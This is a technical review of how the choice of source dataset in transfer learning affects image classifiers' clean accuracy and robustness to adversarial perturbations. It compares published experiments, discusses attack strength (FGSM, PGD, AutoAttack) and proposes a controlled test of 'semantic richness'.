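# Choosing a source dataset for transfer learning: accuracy against adversarial robustness

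## Background: transfer learning and how adversarial robustness is measured

Transfer learning means training a model on one dataset and then adapting it to another. People use it when they have too little data of their own. A few thousand labelled X-rays, for example, are far fewer than it takes to train a good image classifier from scratch. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of ways to adapt image classifiers, lists medical imaging and aerospace among the fields with this problem. Someone with too little data downloads a model that others have already trained, so choosing a model also means choosing the data it learned from. The benchmark covers 40 models, whose training data include ImageNet-1k (about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes), the much larger ImageNet-22k, and LAION-2B (roughly two billion web images with captions).

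Most people choose a source dataset by the accuracy it gives on their own task. A few experiments suggest that a richer source dataset raises this accuracy but makes the adapted model easier to fool with small deliberate changes to its input. Whether that holds depends a good deal on how one measures robustness to these changes.

### Source, target and fine-tuning

Pre-training is the model's first round of learning, and the source dataset is the data it learns from in that round. The target dataset holds the data for the user's task. Pre-training produces a backbone, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers (its features), and a final layer that turns those features into a score for each class. The source classes are rarely the ones the user needs, so the user replaces the final layer with a new one.

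In full fine-tuning, the user then continues training all the weights on the target dataset, usually taking smaller steps in the backbone than in the new layer. In linear probing, the user freezes the backbone and trains only the new layer. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, call linear probing partial fine-tuning. Other methods add or change a small set of weights inside the backbone; Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, compare five of them. The natural baseline for all these methods is a model trained from scratch, starting from random weights and using only the target dataset.

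Transfer learning can raise accuracy substantially. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, Zhang and colleagues got 60.6% from a small network trained from scratch, 86.5% from linear probing on an ImageNet backbone and 89.8% from full fine-tuning. On photographs of car models, however, linear probing did much worse than training from scratch (41.9% against 74.5%), presumably because the frozen ImageNet features did not distinguish the cars very well.

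### What an attacker may do

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model err. The usual formulation follows Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Write x for the image, y for its correct label, θ for the model's weights and L for the loss, the quantity that training pushes down and that grows as the model becomes more wrong. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that achieves

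max L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The term ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker may therefore alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. Digital images usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so researchers write ε as a fraction of 255. At ε = 1/255, each value can change by at most one level.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such tiny changes matter because their effects add up across an image. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who changes every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. This shift grows with n, even though each value still changes by only ε. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values,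 so at ε = 1/255 the total shifts by about 590m. Neural networks are not linear in this way, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

A threat model specifies which changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. Results are hard to interpret without it, because accuracy depends heavily on ε. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. The classifier was correct on 94.1% of unaltered test images, 66.5% at ε = 1/255 and 3.7% at ε = 3/255. Studies of fine-tuning use different values of ε. Li and colleagues use 1/255 and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses 4/255, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

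### Weak and strong attacks

Researchers cannot in practice compute the maximum exactly for a network of realistic size. Instead, they run an attack, which is an approximate search for the δ that gives this maximum. Some attacks search much more thoroughly than others.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, computes how the loss would change with each pixel, then takes a single step that moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed for speed, not to find the best perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. After each step, it recomputes the directions and brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit. PGD-10 uses ten steps.

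*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on each image. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and checks the model's scores, without using gradients. An image counts toward the model's robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail.

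A model's measured robustness depends on the attack used. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on perturbed images to make it resistant to attack (adversarial training). Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, but at ε = 8/255 it fell to 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on a model from the same paper and got 44.0%. An attack can miss perturbations that would fool the model, so each of these accuracies under attack is an upper limit on the model's true robustness.

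The error is often much bigger than that. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss can round to zero, so PGD has no direction to move in. One CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested kept 79.7% accuracy under their improved PGD with the usual loss, but 40.2% under the full set of four attacks. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 models from published papers, and the drop was more than ten points for 13 of them.

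A weak attack can also rank two models in the wrong order, which is a more serious problem when comparing ways to pre-train. Zhang and colleagues tested models on a dataset of flower species with ε = 0.5, presumably half of one level out of 255. Under PGD-10, the model trained from scratch kept 56.0% accuracy and the fine-tuned model kept 27.9%. Under AutoAttack at the same ε, the model trained from scratch kept only 3.5%, while the fine-tuned model kept 11.4%. The paper describes the fine-tuned model as worse on every criterion, which these flower results contradict. The fine-tuned model stayed behind under AutoAttack on the other six target datasets, but its deficit on the car photographs shrank from 35 percentage points to one.

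Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimal test for a new defence, but passing it does not guarantee robustness. It remains the common standard, and RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, relies on it. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built sets of attacks that match or beat AutoAttack on most of the 13 defences they tried. When they varied ε, all ten ImageNet models in their comparison moved by at least two places in the ranking. They recommend plotting accuracy over a range of ε instead of reporting it at a single value.

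PGD and most of AutoAttack are white-box attacks, which require the model's weights. An attacker without them can compute a perturbation on another model and apply it to the target. These transferred attacks work surprisingly often, but they are weaker. Seven steps of PGD on its own weights reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' classifier to 50.0%. Perturbations from a separately trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, and those from a copy trained only on unaltered images reduced it to 86.0%, barely below its normal accuracy. Robustness to transferred attacks is therefore poor evidence of robustness to white-box ones. Attackers of fine-tuned models often have partial access, since anyone can download a public backbone even when the fine-tuned weights are private.

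### Three measures that can disagree

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and ε. Zhang and colleagues add the decline ratio:

decline ratio = (clean accuracy − robust accuracy) / clean accuracy.

A higher ratio means a less robust model. They introduced it for comparisons between models whose clean accuracies lie far apart.

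In a hypothetical example, an attack lowers model A's accuracy from 90% to 45% and model B's from 50% to 40%. Model A is better by robust accuracy (45% against 40%), but model B is better by decline ratio, because it loses a fifth of its correct answers (10/50) while A loses half (45/90).

Of the two, A is the better one to deploy because it classifies more images correctly with or without an attack. The decline ratio measures only the share of its accuracy that a model loses under attack, which makes inaccurate models look better than they are. A classifier that answers "cat" to every image, for example, has a decline ratio of zero. Changing the source dataset usually changes clean accuracy too, so the ratio and accuracy under attack can easily rank the sources differently. A study that reports only the ratio omits how many images the model gets right, which is what a user most needs to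 know.

Robustness to distribution shift, unlike adversarial robustness, concerns natural differences between the training data and the data a model is used on, such as sketches instead of photographs, which no attacker has chosen. The two kinds of robustness can change differently. When Li and colleagues tracked models during fine-tuning, accuracy on shifted data stayed close to ordinary accuracy, while adversarial robustness rose early and then declined.

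### Robust and non-robust features

The most widely accepted account of why perturbations work comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to share the label's sign:

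average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has done the worst that the threat model allows to each image:

average of [lowest value of y·f(x + δ) over all allowed δ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature predicts the label well on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong label.

In a photograph of a cat, the outline of the head and ears covers a large area, and erasing it takes large changes to many pixels. The whiskers are strong evidence of a cat, but they are only a few thin, faint lines, so an attacker can remove them or draw them onto a dog with small changes to the pixels. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) uses whiskers as an example of a non-robust feature that is a small part of something people recognise. Other non-robust features may be patterns that people cannot see.

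Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features carry information about the label. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a new class at random, and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class. They then gave the image the new label. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled; a picture that plainly shows a dog might be labelled "ship". A new model trained on these images scored 63.3% on the normal test set, where guessing would score 10%. Very little except the perturbations connected the images to their labels, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the new class. When the new class instead followed a fixed rule, so that the visible content consistently indicated the wrong class, the model still scored 43.7%. The same idea explains why attacks transfer between models, since networks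 that learn from similar data tend to pick up similar non-robust features.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that their account in terms of features is incomplete. Crawford and colleagues tested whether perturbations aimed at one model also affected four others that differed only in their random starting weights. A perturbation that has little effect on the others probably exploits a quirk of one network and not a feature of the data. By their measure, 64% of the successful perturbations at ε = 1/255 had little effect on the other models, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. The feature account therefore seems to fit large perturbations better than very small ones, and some of the fine-tuning experiments use very small ones.

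### What "semantic richness" means

Semantic richness is the amount of meaningful content in a dataset that a model needs to solve its task. It has no agreed measure. Zhang and colleagues come closest to defining it when they describe the difficulty of a source task as "the amount of semantics in the dataset necessary to solve the task", but they do not quantify it.

In practice people use the term, or words like "large" and "diverse", for several things that can vary independently:

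- **Number of images.** Adding more photographs of the same classes changes nothing else.
- **Number of classes.** A dataset can cover ten kinds of object or twenty thousand with the same number of images.
- **Resolution.** Shrinking every photograph removes fine texture but leaves the labels as they were.
- **Label detail.** The same pictures of dogs can all have the label "dog", or each can have the name of a breed or a full caption.

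Real sources differ in most of these four properties at once. The version of ImageNet that Li and colleagues use has 14 million images in 21,843 classes. That is about ten times as many images and over twenty times as many classes as ImageNet-1k, and many of the labels are narrower. If a backbone pretrained on one is less robust than a backbone pretrained on the other, we cannot tell which difference is responsible. Zhang and colleagues controlled for two of the four properties by choosing CIFAR-10 and a set of animal photographs from ImageNet, each with 50,000 training images and ten classes. The original photographs in the two sources still differ greatly in resolution.

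## Controlled comparisons of richer and poorer source datasets

### Two sources of equal size

The claim that a richer source dataset reduces robustness rests mainly on one experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They suspected that a network relies more on non-robust features when its source task is difficult, so they pre-trained one model on ten ImageNet animal classes, the richer source, and another on CIFAR-10. They then fully fine-tuned each model on two targets: Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, and NICO, a dataset of animals and vehicles photographed in varied surroundings.

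| Target | Source | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Decline ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 10 ImageNet animals | 75.91 | 17.03 | 77.56 |
| Pets | CIFAR-10 | 62.85 | 26.49 | 57.85 |
| NICO | 10 ImageNet animals | 88.90 | 41.71 | 53.08 |
| NICO | CIFAR-10 | 77.76 | 47.72 | 38.63 |

On both targets, pre-training on animal photographs gave higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than pre-training on CIFAR-10. Out of 1,000 pet photographs, the model pre-trained on animals would get about 759 right without an attack and 170 under attack. The model pre-trained on CIFAR-10 would get about 629 and 265. CIFAR-10, the poorer source, gave higher robust accuracy itself, so the result does not depend on the decline ratio.

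Whether the poorer source is the better choice depends on how often attacks happen. On Pets, the CIFAR-10 source gains 9.46 points on images altered by attackers and loses 13.06 on the rest. If attackers alter a share p of the images, this source gives more correct answers overall only when 9.46p > 13.06(1 − p), which means p above 58%. On NICO the threshold is 65%. Most systems probably face far fewer attacks than that. The threshold would be lower if an error under attack harms the user much more than an ordinary one.

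### Training with no source at all

For seven targets, the same paper compares models that use the full ImageNet-1k source with models trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, and attacked each model with PGD-10 at ε = 0.5. One target, Alphabet, is an artificial set they made by shifting the 26 letters around and adding random noise. It has 1,000 training images per letter.

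| Target | Scratch: clean / robust (%) | Linear probing: clean / robust (%) | Full fine-tuning: clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.62 / 40.23 | 86.45 / 3.38 | 89.78 / 15.70 |
| NICO | 81.29 / 53.45 | 91.03 / 10.34 | 94.27 / 28.33 |
| Flowers | 61.29 / 55.96 | 87.98 / 8.23 | 91.98 / 27.86 |
| Cars | 74.54 / 53.61 | 41.90 / 0.12 | 81.25 / 18.57 |
| Food | 74.52 / 28.24 | 58.59 / 0.74 | 78.93 / 22.30 |
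| CIFAR-10 | 95.44 / 57.33 | 78.48 / 0.00 | 95.54 / 1.34 |
| Alphabet | 100.00 / 99.92 | 59.60 / 0.00 | 99.94 / 2.90 |

Under this attack, the scratch model has the highest robust accuracy on every target and the linear-probed model the lowest. Linear probing is also less accurate than full fine-tuning on every target, so based on these results, the only reason to prefer it is that it takes less compute.

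The clean accuracy that pre-training adds in return varies a lot between target datasets. On Pets it adds 29 points. On CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, where the scratch models were already very accurate, it adds no meaningful clean accuracy and removes nearly all the robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compare its effect in these two cases to poisoning, because the model behaves normally on normal images but fails on particular altered ones. Training from scratch is at least worth trying when there is enough target data to produce an accurate model.

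An independent comparison agrees, but its attack favoured the models trained from scratch because the attacker had only the public ImageNet backbone. Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, trained ResNet-18 models on five target datasets, with and without ImageNet pre-training. The attacker searched for a perturbation that pushed one of the backbone's final features to an extreme value and the others to zero, then tested the perturbed image on the trained model. On dog breeds, this fooled the linear-probed model on 96% of the images it had classified correctly, the fully fine-tuned model on 89% and the scratch model on 6%. On flowers, the figures were 86%, 14% and 3%.

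Multiplying clean accuracy by the share of correct answers that survived the attack gives the share of images each model got right both before and after it. For dogs, this is 8.7% with full fine-tuning and 66.5% with training from scratch. For flowers, it is 82.2% and 84.8%. The model trained from scratch is ahead on all five targets, but it was likely to do well because it shares no weights with the backbone the attacker used. The perturbations could also be very large, up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 102 out of 255 levels. The experiment is good evidence that anyone who can download a backbone can attack models fine-tuned from it, but it doesn't show which model would better resist an attacker who has that model's own weights.

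### From no source to full ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues used Pets and NICO in both experiments, so the results on these two datasets can be listed in a single order, from no source dataset to the richest.

| Source | Images / classes | Pets: clean / robust (%) | NICO: clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (scratch) | – | 60.62 / 40.23 | 81.29 / 53.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 / 10 | 62.85 / 26.49 | 77.76 / 47.72 |
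| 10 ImageNet animals | 50,000 / 10 | 75.91 / 17.03 | 88.90 / 41.71 |
| Full ImageNet-1k | about 1.3 million / 1,000 | 89.78 / 15.70 | 94.27 / 28.33 |

The first and last rows come from the seven-target comparison, which used ResNet-18 and PGD-10 at ε = 0.5. These are the paper's main settings, so the middle rows probably share them. If they do not, only comparisons within each pair of rows are reliable.

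Robust accuracy falls at every step on both targets, by about 25 points in total on each, but the largest drops come at different steps. On Pets, more than half of the loss (13.7 points) comes at the step to CIFAR-10, the poorest source. Going from ten animal classes to all of ImageNet, with about 25 times as many images and 100 times as many classes, lowers robust accuracy by only another 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. On NICO, that same step lowers it by 13.4 points, its largest drop. A steady effect of richness on robustness is hard to see in these results.

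CIFAR-10 is also a poor source for either target. Compared with no pre-training, it lowers clean accuracy on NICO by 3.5 points and robust accuracy by 5.7. On Pets, it raises clean accuracy by 2.2 points but lowers robust accuracy by 13.7. Going by these figures, a user who cares most about robustness would do better to skip pre-training than to look for a semantically poor source.

### A stronger attack shrinks the gap

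All the robust accuracies on the ladder were measured with PGD-10 at ε = 0.5, and both the perturbation size and the attack strength need closer examination.

The 0.5 must be on the scale of 0 to 255. On a scale of 0 to 1, it would let an attacker turn every image the same plain grey, since no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle. No classifier could then do better than guess, yet the scratch model for Alphabet got 99.7% right under AutoAttack. Results from Li and colleagues also fit the 0–255 reading. Their vision transformer, fine-tuned on Caltech-256, a set of images of everyday objects, kept about 10% robust accuracy under PGD at ε = 1/255. Robust accuracies of 15% to 30% at half that ε are about what one would expect.

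A change of half a level is too small for an ordinary image file to record, because the file stores only whole levels. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 therefore measures how sensitive a model is to changes very close to each image, and an attacker who has to submit a file would need at least one full level. Under PGD-10 at ε = 2.0, the fine-tuned models kept at most 0.24% robust accuracy on any target. The models trained from scratch kept less than 7% on every target except Flowers (39.3%) and Alphabet (95.7%).

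Zhang and colleagues also ran FGSM and AutoAttack on the scratch and fully fine-tuned models. At ε = 0.5, robust accuracy was:

| Target | Scratch: FGSM / PGD-10 / AutoAttack (%) | Fine-tuned: FGSM / PGD-10 / AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 38.18 / 40.23 / 5.61 | 26.25 / 15.70 / 1.04 |
| NICO | 51.88 / 53.45 / 13.06 | 39.02 / 28.33 / 5.57 |
| Flowers | 55.20 / 55.96 / 3.48 | 39.00 / 27.86 / 11.35 |
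| Cars | 52.20 / 53.61 / 3.46 | 25.06 / 18.57 / 2.46 |
| Food | 28.86 / 28.24 / 2.45 | 12.19 / 22.30 / 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.10 / 57.33 / 18.61 | 24.52 / 1.34 / 0.41 |
| Alphabet | 99.87 / 99.92 / 99.69 | 75.83 / 2.90 / 0.00 |

PGD-10 seems to have worked badly on the scratch models. It should find more errors than FGSM, but it found slightly fewer on five of the seven. The clearest case is Flowers, where the scratch model had 39.3% accuracy under PGD-10 at ε = 2.0 but only 3.5% under AutoAttack at ε = 0.5. Most of its apparent robustness on Flowers therefore came from PGD-10 failing to find errors. One possible cause is the vanishing gradient that Croce and Hein found in very confident models. The small step size may also have contributed. At ε/8 per step, ten steps can move a pixel only 1.25ε in total, which leaves little room to correct a bad start. The PGD attack that Li and colleagues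 used could move it 3.75ε.

On the fine-tuned models, PGD-10 worked much better than FGSM except on Food. The main comparison therefore compared fine-tuned models under a fairly effective attack with scratch models that were mostly under an ineffective one. With AutoAttack, the scratch model's lead shrinks from 24.5 points to 4.6 on Pets and from 25.1 to 7.5 on NICO. On Flowers, AutoAttack reverses the order, and the fine-tuned model is ahead even by decline ratio (87.7% against 94.3%). Food is another exception to the paper's claim that fine-tuned models always do worse. Under FGSM at ε = 2.0, the fine-tuned model scored 4.97% on Food and the scratch model 4.29%.

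The finding holds on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, where the models trained from scratch kept 18.6% and 99.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and the fine-tuned ones kept almost none. On the other five targets, both kinds of model are so close to zero that the difference matters little to a user. A pet classifier that gets 5.6% of attacked images right is no more usable than one that gets 1.0% right. Testing with a smaller ε might show a clearer difference.

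The comparison of CIFAR-10 with the ImageNet animals has only PGD-10 figures, and its gaps were already smaller, at 9.5 points on Pets and 6.0 on NICO. If AutoAttack shrank them in the same proportion as the gaps between scratch and fine-tuned models, each would be about two points. They might also reverse, as the gap on Flowers did. A model that starts from a less useful source may end up more like a scratch model, and PGD-10 would then overstate its robustness for the same reason. Running AutoAttack on the four models would settle this and is the easiest way to improve the experiment.

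### Other differences between the two sources

Even if the gap is real, semantic richness may not be the cause. The most obvious alternative is resolution. Enlarging a tiny CIFAR-10 image adds pixels but no detail, so a backbone trained on such images probably learns little about fur or other fine textures. Small perturbations can easily alter fine texture, so a backbone that doesn't rely on it might well be both less accurate and more robust, which is the pattern in the results.

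The sources also differ in subject matter, since CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, while the other source has only animals, like Pets. Closeness to the target could by itself explain the higher clean accuracy. It is less likely to explain the lower robust accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues found in another experiment that robustness tends to be worse when source and target are less alike.

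The amount of fine-tuning also complicates the comparison. When Li and colleagues tracked their models on Caltech-256, robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10% as training went on. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within the first 1,000 steps. Stopping at a different step can therefore change robust accuracy by about 15 points, which is more than the gap between the two sources, although that gap was measured with a different network and ε. A model pretrained on a more useful source probably learns the target sooner, so after the same number of steps it would be further into the decline.

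Zhang and colleagues' main results are also the best accuracies from a search over learning rates and optimizers, not averages over repeated runs. A learning rate that suits one source may move the weights further from their starting point than one that suits another, which could itself affect robustness. Finally, the study compares only two sources, and both targets contain animals, so the result might not hold for X-rays or satellite images.

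### Later studies

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the two-source comparison, with either a modern or an older backbone. Li and colleagues later used a modern backbone but only one source dataset. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) also uses a single source, comparing different ways of pre-training on ImageNet. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) compares sources, including on a vision transformer, but measures robustness to natural shifts rather than attacks.

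The most recent study of fine-tuned models under attack, *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026), does not help much in comparing source datasets. All three of its networks started from ImageNet before being fine-tuned on four small-image datasets, and there was no model trained from scratch for comparison. Some of the figures also look wrong. For DenseNet, random noise and FGSM gave exactly the same lowest and highest accuracies on two of the datasets. FGSM follows the gradient and should do far more damage than random noise, so there may be an error in the evaluation or in the tables.

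The evidence for the two-source effect therefore still comes only from the original four models, tested under one fairly weak attack. Some other experiments have found that pre-training makes models more robust, which is another reason not to generalise from these four.

### An experiment that would isolate semantic richness

In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) offer a useful model for a better test. They investigated whether the images or the task makes classifiers of handwritten digits more robust than classifiers of CIFAR-10 objects. They first enlarged the digits to the size of CIFAR-10 images and trained 20 networks of each of three types on each dataset, using the same 20 sets of starting weights for both. Then they blended the two datasets by averaging a digit image and an object image pixel by pixel. One network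 can learn to name the digit and another to name the object from the same kind of blended image, so any difference in robustness must come from the task.

They found that the images and the task both matter. They also pre-trained on one dataset before training on the other, and the robustness associated with the first dataset carried over only some of the time. The study has weaknesses of its own, since it used only FGSM and scored robustness by

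R = (1 / (f(0)·ε₁)) × ∫ f(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε₁,

where f(ε) is accuracy at perturbation size ε. Since f(ε)/f(0) is one minus the decline ratio at that ε, R is just one minus the average decline ratio and shares its bias. But the idea of keeping the images and changing the task is exactly what the work on source datasets lacks.

Researchers could run a controlled comparison on a single pool of 50,000 animal photographs from ImageNet. ImageNet's classes form a hierarchy, so the same photographs can have ten broad labels (dog, bird, snake) or a hundred narrow ones (breeds and species). Pre-training one network on each set of labels would change how much semantic detail the task requires without changing the images.

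Two more comparisons would cover the main alternatives. The first would keep ten labels and 50,000 photographs but vary how many species each label includes. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) uses this design to test robustness to natural shifts, where cutting the number of subclasses by up to a factor of three made no difference. Nobody seems to have tried it with adversarial attacks. The second would shrink the animal photographs to 32 pixels square and enlarge them again, keeping the labels unchanged. If a model pre-trained on these blurred photographs were as robust as the one pre-trained on CIFAR-10, resolution would be enough to explain the original result.

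Each version would need several runs from matched starting weights, a model trained from scratch for comparison, and some targets with no animals in them. The researchers should measure accuracy and robustness throughout fine-tuning, so that they can compare models at equal clean accuracy as well as at the end. They should use AutoAttack at several values of ε, including some below half a level, where ordinary models still classify a fair number of images correctly. With only 50,000 images per source and a network as small as ResNet-18, this would not take much computing power. If narrow labels on identical photographs lowered robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy, that would be good evidence that semantic richness itself is responsible for the difference.

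## Experiments in which pre-training improved robustness

Not every experiment agrees that pre-training makes a model easier to fool. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, found that fine-tuned classifiers were both more accurate and more robust than classifiers trained from scratch. They used no adversarial training on either dataset, so the result conflicts directly with the ImageNet experiments. (The first author, Yinghua Zhang, is not the Jiaming Zhang who led *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*.)

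### Digits and small photographs

The study covers five pairs of datasets, each with a small target.

| Source (training images) | Target (training images) | Content |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000) | USPS (74) | Handwritten digits, both |
| USPS (7,400) | MNIST (600) | Handwritten digits, both |
| SVHN (604,000) | MNIST (600) | Digits on coloured backgrounds, then handwritten digits |
| SVHN (604,000) | SynDigits (4,800) | Digits on coloured backgrounds, both |
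| CIFAR-10 (45,000) | STL-10 (4,500) | Small photographs of objects, both |

All images were 32×32 pixels. The digit classifiers had five layers, and the photograph classifiers were much larger networks. The researchers trained each target model from scratch or by full fine-tuning, then attacked it with FGSM at several values of ε.

Fine-tuning raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on all five pairs, and the gain under attack grew with ε. For SVHN to MNIST at ε = 0.125, the fine-tuned model scored 84.96% and the model trained from scratch scored 50.86%. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so this ε is probably about 16 levels out of 255, or 32 times the 0.5 levels used in Jiaming Zhang's main tests. Digits can tolerate larger changes than photographs because their strokes contrast strongly with the background.

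The researchers attacked only images that the model had already classified correctly. Their accuracy under attack therefore seems to be the share of those images that the model still classified correctly, which is one minus the decline ratio. If so, the decline ratios are 15.0% for the fine-tuned model and 49.1% for the model trained from scratch.

Pre-training helped most when target images were scarce. With 50 labelled MNIST digits, the model trained from scratch had 91.59% clean accuracy and 71.45% accuracy under attack at ε = 16/255, while the fine-tuned model had 96.58% and 85.49%. (91.59% is very high for 50 digits, so the 50 may be a count per class.) As the number of digits increased to 500, the scratch model improved on both measures, while the fine-tuned model hardly changed.

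*Two Sides of the Same Coin* suggests two reasons for the gain. One is that the fine-tuned model has seen more data. The other is that fine-tuning makes the loss change more slowly as the image changes. The researchers support the second reason by measuring the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which was usually smaller for the fine-tuned model.

A small gradient can also mean that the model is confident, however. With two classes, if p is the probability the model gives the correct class and z is the difference between the two class scores, then

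‖∇L‖ = (1 − p)·‖∇z‖.

Raising p from 0.9 to 0.999 makes the gradient 100 times smaller, even if the class scores are equally sensitive to the image. The fine-tuned models were more accurate and probably more confident, so the gradients are weak evidence that they were more stable.

### Larger and closer sources

Two more experiments varied the source while keeping MNIST as the target. One used 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 100,000 or 500,000 SVHN images for pre-training. Clean accuracy and robustness both rose with the number of images, and even the smallest source gave better results than training from scratch.

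This is a cleaner test than comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet animals, because only the number of images changed, while the classes, resolution and labels stayed the same. If "richer" means only more images of the same things, the result contradicts the claim that a richer source lowers robustness. It does not show what happens with more classes or more detailed labels.

In the other experiment, the researchers compared SVHN with USPS, using 5,000 source images and 600 MNIST images in each case. USPS, which looks more like MNIST, gave higher clean accuracy and robustness under FGSM. It is arguably also the poorer source, since its images are plain handwritten digits without the varied backgrounds of SVHN. The result therefore fits the idea that poorer sources give more robust models, but similarity to the target explains it equally well.

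The closer source had a cost. The model pre-trained on USPS was easier to fool with perturbations made on its own source model.

### Attacks made on the source model

This weakness was severe for the model pre-trained on MNIST and fine-tuned on 74 USPS digits. Perturbations made on the MNIST model at ε = 0.125 reduced the fine-tuned model's accuracy to 17.53%, while a USPS model trained from scratch kept more than 80%. Chin and colleagues found a similar weakness in models fine-tuned from ImageNet.

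The researchers also tested an attacker without the exact source model. They fine-tuned two copies of an SVHN model, one on MNIST and one on USPS, and used the MNIST copy to attack the USPS copy, which kept 70.59% accuracy. At least for this pair, a model was therefore much less vulnerable when it shared a source model with the attacker's model than when it was fine-tuned from the attacker's model.

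To compare these attacks with white-box ones, *Two Sides of the Same Coin* defines

γ = (a_b − a_w) / a_w,

where a_b is accuracy under perturbations from the other model and a_w is accuracy under FGSM on the model's own weights. Usually γ is positive, because an attacker with less information does less damage. For the model fine-tuned from MNIST to USPS it was negative at ε = 0.125, so the attack without access to the weights worked better than the attack with access.

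That casts doubt on the white-box result for this pair. An attacker who has the fine-tuned weights can still use perturbations from the public source model, so the fine-tuned model's true white-box accuracy is at most 17.53%. FGSM gave a higher figure because it missed perturbations that the other attack found. The scratch model's true white-box accuracy is also unknown, so we cannot tell which model is more robust. The other four pairs might have the same problem, since the researchers used FGSM throughout.

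### Higher accuracy as the cause

A later and broader study offers a different reason why pre-training can help. In *A Study of the Effects of Transfer Learning on Adversarial Robustness*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2024) fine-tuned models on 12 target datasets with varying amounts of data. They used supervised pre-training, which needs labelled images, and self-supervised pre-training, which does not. They measured empirical robustness, which is accuracy under actual attacks, and certified robustness, which requires a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can change the model's answer.

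They concluded that transfer learning improves robustness by raising clean accuracy, not by carrying robustness over from the source. The definition of the decline ratio makes the distinction clear:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − decline ratio).

Suppose pre-training raises clean accuracy from 60% to 80% and the decline ratio stays at 50%. Robust accuracy then rises from 30% to 40%. The user gets more correct answers under attack, but the attack still turns half of the model's correct answers wrong.

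The gains in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* are too large to be explained by higher clean accuracy alone. In the test with 50 digits, the rise in clean accuracy would have taken accuracy under attack from 71.45% to about 75.3%, but the fine-tuned model reached 85.49%. If the reported figures cover only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, higher clean accuracy explains none of the gain. Either way, the decline ratio must have fallen too, at least under FGSM.

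Higher clean accuracy does not guarantee higher robust accuracy. In the ImageNet experiments, pre-training raised clean accuracy on Pets by 29 points but lowered robust accuracy under every attack. The explanation works only if something keeps the decline ratio from rising, and adversarial training on the target is an obvious candidate. Vaishnavi and colleagues were looking for ways to train robust networks with little data, so their fine-tuning was probably adversarial. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, who used adversarial training on both source and target, also reported in 2019 that pre-training improved robustness.

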